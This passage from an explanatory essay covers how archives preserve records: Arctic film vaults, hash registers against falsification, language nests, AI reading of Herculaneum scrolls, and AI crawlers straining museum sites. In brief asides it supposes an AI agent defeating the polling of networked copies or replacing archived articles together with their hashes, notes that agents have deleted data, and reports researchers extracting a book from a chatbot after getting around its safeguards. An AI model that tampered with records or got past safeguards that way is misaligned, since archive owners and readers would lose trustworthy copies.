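Offline stores lack this constant checking, but they are out of reach. The Arctic World Archive keeps film in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard. Technicians turn depositors' data into images that look like masses of tiny QR codes, and a guide printed on the film explains how to read them. According to the BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works*, institutions, companies and individuals from more than 30 countries made over 100 deposits in the archive's first eight years. Arctic World Archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard* (2026) reports that more than 25 organisations, including UNESCO, took part in its biggest deposit so far, in February 2026.

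The software company GitHub also has a vault in the same mine (GitHub, *Arctic Code Vault*). Two other projects use materials that need less equipment to read. Memory of Mankind prints on ceramic tablets and stores them in an Austrian salt mine (American Ceramic Society, *Ceramic tablets may help preserve the world's knowledge for future generations*). The Rosetta Project etches pages about languages onto nickel disks.

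| Store | Form | Contents | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic World Archive | Film | Whatever depositors pay to store, such as Vatican manuscripts | A magnifier for the guide, then a scanner and a computer |
| GitHub's vault | Film | 21 terabytes of public software code, as it stood on 2 February 2020 | The same |
| Memory of Mankind | Ceramic tablets | Texts, at up to five million characters a tablet | A 10× magnifier |
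| Rosetta Disk | Nickel disk | Over 13,000 pages on more than 1,500 languages | A microscope |

An archive that reuses its offline tapes every ninety days can overwrite the last true copy of a record before anybody notices that the record has been falsified. Film avoids this problem because nobody can edit a reel after exposing it, so a reel made before the falsification will still hold the true version, however late somebody notices.

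However, the film holds only what somebody selected and paid for. GitHub saved the current version of each active project but not its history, and left out larger binary files from all but the most popular projects. Film capacity is also limited. GitHub's 21 terabytes filled 186 reels, so the 858 terabytes that burned on South Korea's G-Drive would have needed about 7,600 at the same density. The two Arctic vaults share a chamber, so one accident could ruin both. As a precaution, GitHub keeps duplicate reels of 17,000 leading projects at other libraries, including Stanford's and the modern Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt, according to its *Our Approach*.

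LOCKSS objects to "dark" archives, whose contents can't be accessed until an emergency, because nobody can be confident that the data are intact without reading them regularly. This is a fair criticism of vaults that seal their film reels and never sample them, but vaults are still worth keeping because an AI agent that could defeat the polling of networked copies still couldn't reach the film.

The Rosetta Disk includes the first chapters of Genesis in as many languages as its makers could collect, so that a future reader who knows one of the languages can use it to decipher others. Its 13,000 pages cover 1,500 languages, an average of fewer than nine pages each, which would help a linguist a great deal but would not teach anyone to hold a conversation.

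### How to show that a file has changed

Protecting records against falsification requires a different method, because readers have to know that something is wrong before they look for an unaltered copy. Suppose a newspaper wants readers in 2060 to be able to check that its issues from 2026 haven't been changed.

1. It runs each issue through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.
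2. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash stands for the whole year.
3. It publishes that hash, with the date, where many people will hold copies. In 1995 the company Surety began printing one every week in the classified pages of the *New York Times*.
4. In 2060 a reader hashes her copy of an issue and follows the chain of pairs up to the published value. If the values match, her copy is identical to the one from 2026.

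*2 P2P or Not 2 P2P?* compares a dated register of this kind to a notary public, who can show which of two documents came first. The register has to be public and widely copied. If the archive kept the only list of hashes, an agent that controlled its systems could replace the article and its hash together. LOCKSS avoids relying on one official list for this reason, calling it "an alarmingly central point of failure".

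A hash mismatch shows that a file has changed, but not who changed it, and recovering the original contents still requires another copy. The change may also be innocent. Joanne Shortland, an archivist at the Jaguar Daimler Heritage Trust, told the BBC that she has to keep moving files to new formats as old ones become obsolete. Every conversion produces a new hash, so an archive has to register the new file and keep the old one so that its maintenance doesn't look like tampering.

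A matching hash doesn't show that the contents are true. If the SS had registered the hash of a digital copy of the Theresienstadt film in 1944, it would still match today, even though the film is a lie. A registration date proves that a document existed by that day, but not that it didn't exist earlier. If somebody produces a letter in 2030 that is supposedly from 1975, its absence from every register is very weak evidence that it is fake, because almost no genuine letters from 1975 are registered either. Registering today's archives would make them harder to alter from now on, but it would also give any fakes already in them a date that makes them seem more credible.

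Some cameras attach a digital signature to each photograph when they take it, so the check starts closer to the event. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates after a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it had not taken. A working signature shows only that a camera took the picture, and the scene may still have been staged, as it was at Theresienstadt.

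### Keeping people in practice

Listing a song in a register or storing it in a vault does not get people to sing it. A recording of a grandmother cannot answer a child's question, correct his grammar or give him a reason to reply in her language. The revivals of Hebrew and Wampanoag used written records, but they produced native speakers only when adults began speaking the languages to babies.

*Language nests* are preschools where fluent speakers, often from the grandparents' generation, look after small children entirely in the endangered language. Children can therefore learn the language even if their parents never did. Māori communities opened the first nest in New Zealand in 1982, and within about ten years there were more than 800, with over 14,000 children. The results have been mixed. The share of Māori who could hold a conversation in the language fell from about 25% in the 1996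 census to 21% in 2013. Nests take children only until they start school, and many of the children probably spoke English at home. The decline might have been steeper without the nests, but there is no way to test this.

In California, where some languages had only a few elderly speakers left, campaigners began a master–apprentice programme in the early 1990s. An elder and an adult learner spend ten or more hours a week cooking, driving and shopping together without using English. The programme produces few speakers, but they are adults who can teach others.

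Crafts also need continued practice to survive. The builders of Japan's Ise Shrine put up a new main sanctuary every twenty years, most recently in 2013, and then take down the old one. A carpenter who helps as a young man can lead the work next time. Unlike museum curators, who preserve original objects, the builders give up the original building each time to preserve the skill of building it.

These methods are slow and fail once nobody is left to teach.

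### Reading what nobody could read

AI has contributed most so far by recovering texts that people had given up on. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of scrolls in Herculaneum to charcoal, and opening the scrolls tends to destroy them. In *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (June 2026), Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues reported the first complete reading of a scroll that is still rolled up. They scanned it with X-rays, traced the wound layers through the scan, flattened them digitally and used a machine-learning model to detect the ink. The text is a work on ethics, apparently by a Stoic.

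"Complete" here means all that is left of the scroll. Earlier attempts to open it by hand destroyed its outer layers, and the surviving core is 8 cm high instead of the usual 19 to 24 cm. It preserves the lower parts of 22 columns on about 860 square centimetres of papyrus. Nine specialists transcribed and checked the text, and marked uncertain letters. On about 4% of the surface, they could see traces of ink but could not read them with confidence.

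The model may have invented some of the letters. Angelotti and colleagues trained it to detect only ink, not letters or words, and gave it squares of papyrus just 0.6 mm wide, too small for it to fill in a likely word. However, the model learned partly from its own earlier predictions, which an expert had refined, and there is no independent record of where the ink is in the column that the team held back for testing. A stronger check comes from another scroll, where a sharper scan made the ink directly visible and it matched the text that an AI-assisted team had read in 2023.

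If the method works on more scrolls, the gain could be very large. The collection has 179 sealed scrolls that may be complete or nearly complete, and they could hold 21,000 to 36,000 columns of text. All the works identified there so far survive nowhere else. But badly compressed scrolls may stay unreadable.

Where the surface itself is gone, a model's restoration is only a guess. Aeneas, which Google DeepMind trained on more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions, suggests text to fill the gaps in damaged ones. Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind's Aeneas helps historians restore, date and attribute provenance* reports that the right answer is among the model's first twenty suggestions 73% of the time when a gap is up to ten characters long, and 58% of the time when the gap's length is unknown.

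Historians also find restoration hard. In a test with 23 of them, those working alone got 39% of the characters wrong, according to ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks*, the 2025 paper that introduced Aeneas, reports that historians using the model did better than either historians or the model alone. But Language Log's *AI for reconstructing degraded Latin text* notes that Aeneas works best where scholars already know many inscriptions from the same place and time. It is therefore well suited to filling a gap in an ordinary epitaph. If the missing words were unusual, the model is likely to supply a common formula instead, which would make the printed text a little more uniform than the ancient one. Scholars put restorations in square brackets, so readers can tell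 them from the surviving text as long as nobody removes the brackets.

### Transcribing what people have kept

Most archives hold handwritten papers that nobody has had time to type out. In a 2024 study, the historian Mark Humphries and colleagues tested language models on English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The models got about 6 to 7% of characters wrong. When a model corrected the output of specialised handwriting software, the error rate fell to 1.8%. By late 2025, Humphries had reported that a newer Google model got roughly one word in a hundred wrong, not counting errors in punctuation and capitals.

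At a word error rate of 1%, a 300-word letter still contains three wrong words on average, and a language model's mistakes tend to be plausible. It may replace a surname with a different surname, which is harder to notice than the gibberish older software might produce. A transcription is therefore very useful for finding a document, but having one is a poor reason to discard the image.

AI also helps transcribe speech. Linguists have long had more recordings of endangered languages than they could transcribe, since one hour of tape can take dozens of hours to write out. Meta says that its Omnilingual speech models get fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages they cover. That should make many recordings searchable for the first time. But this only helps where recordings exist, and someone who knows the language still has to correct the text.

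### Is a trained model a backup?

Language models have been trained on a large part of what people have published. If the libraries burned, perhaps people could use a model to recover the books, though a model may not be a reliable copy of the text it was trained on.

A few books could be recovered almost whole from a language model. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B short passages from books and measured how likely it was to continue them word for word. For 42% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, the model had at least an even chance of reproducing the next fifty tokens (words or parts of words) exactly. In a January 2026 study, a related team extracted nearly 96% of the same book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

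These are among the most copied books in the world. By the same measure, Llama had memorised only about 0.1% of *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 fantasy novel. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that an older model, GPT-J, could reproduce at least 1% of its training data, and was much more likely to reproduce passages that were repeated many times in that data. A model is therefore most reliable for widely copied texts, which are unlikely to disappear anyway.

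A model can memorise only a limited amount of text. John Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that models of this type can memorise about 3.6 bits for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They measured this on much smaller models, but if it holds for Llama's 70 billion parameters, the model could memorise about 31 gigabytes. Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text. Even if the model stored text at a tenth of its normal size, it could hold only about 0.5 per cent of what it was trained on.

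Verifying what a model recites is a worse problem than capacity. Researchers can check the *Harry Potter* passages against the book. If the last copy of an obscure novel were lost, a reader could not tell whether a model had remembered a paragraph or invented one in the same style. Asking a second model would help a little, unless both had learned the same mistake. Scholars would have to treat the recited text as a lead to follow up, like a quotation from a lost Greek play in a later author who sometimes misquotes.

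The companies' training files are a much better backup than the models, because they contain the text itself. But the companies keep most of these files private, can delete them at any time, and make no promise to preserve the originals. According to a US court ruling in June 2025, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Other copies of most of those books surely exist, but probably no one has checked them all.

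### Crawlers and closed doors

In the cases known so far, AI has probably preserved more records than it has destroyed. Owners recovered most of the data that agents are known to have deleted, and scholars now have Greek philosophy that nobody had read for nearly two thousand years. But these cases don't include pages that archives never managed to save, and AI companies' demand for text is increasing the number of such pages.

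AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. In 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with museums and libraries, surveyed 43 institutions with online collections. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 of these blamed AI crawlers. Some noticed the increase only when their site slowed down or stopped working. The sample was small, and institutions with a problem were more likely to answer. But the Wikimedia Foundation also reported that year that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by half since January 2024, mostly because of bots.

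A small museum can pay for bigger servers, block the crawlers or take its collection offline. Blocking is cheapest, but it often blocks researchers' tools and web archives too. Requiring a login may keep the site running, but the museum may lose the readers it digitised the collection for.

Publishers have begun to shut out the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from its saved copies. Reddit restricted the Wayback Machine to Reddit's home page in August 2025. In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab reported that the *New York Times* was blocking the Archive's crawler and the *Guardian* was limiting access to its articles. Nieman Lab found 241 news sites that blocked at least one of the Archive's crawlers, though most belonged to the owner of *USA Today*.

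Blocking doesn't explain every gap. Nieman Lab had earlier found that the number of saved home pages from 100 news sites fell by 87% after May 2025, which the Archive attributed to breakdowns in some of its own projects. Gaps matter because web pages often vanish. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of the pages it sampled from 2013 were no longer available ten years later. Publishers presumably keep their own files, but if nobody else saved an old article, a publisher that quietly rewrote it would hold the only copy.

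The law can address publishers' legitimate grievance and still preserve the record. Since 2013, British law has let a group of major libraries copy UK websites without permission. People can usually read the copies only on library premises, where AI crawlers cannot reach them. This arrangement is inconvenient for readers, and the 2023 cyberattack on the British Library took its web archive offline.
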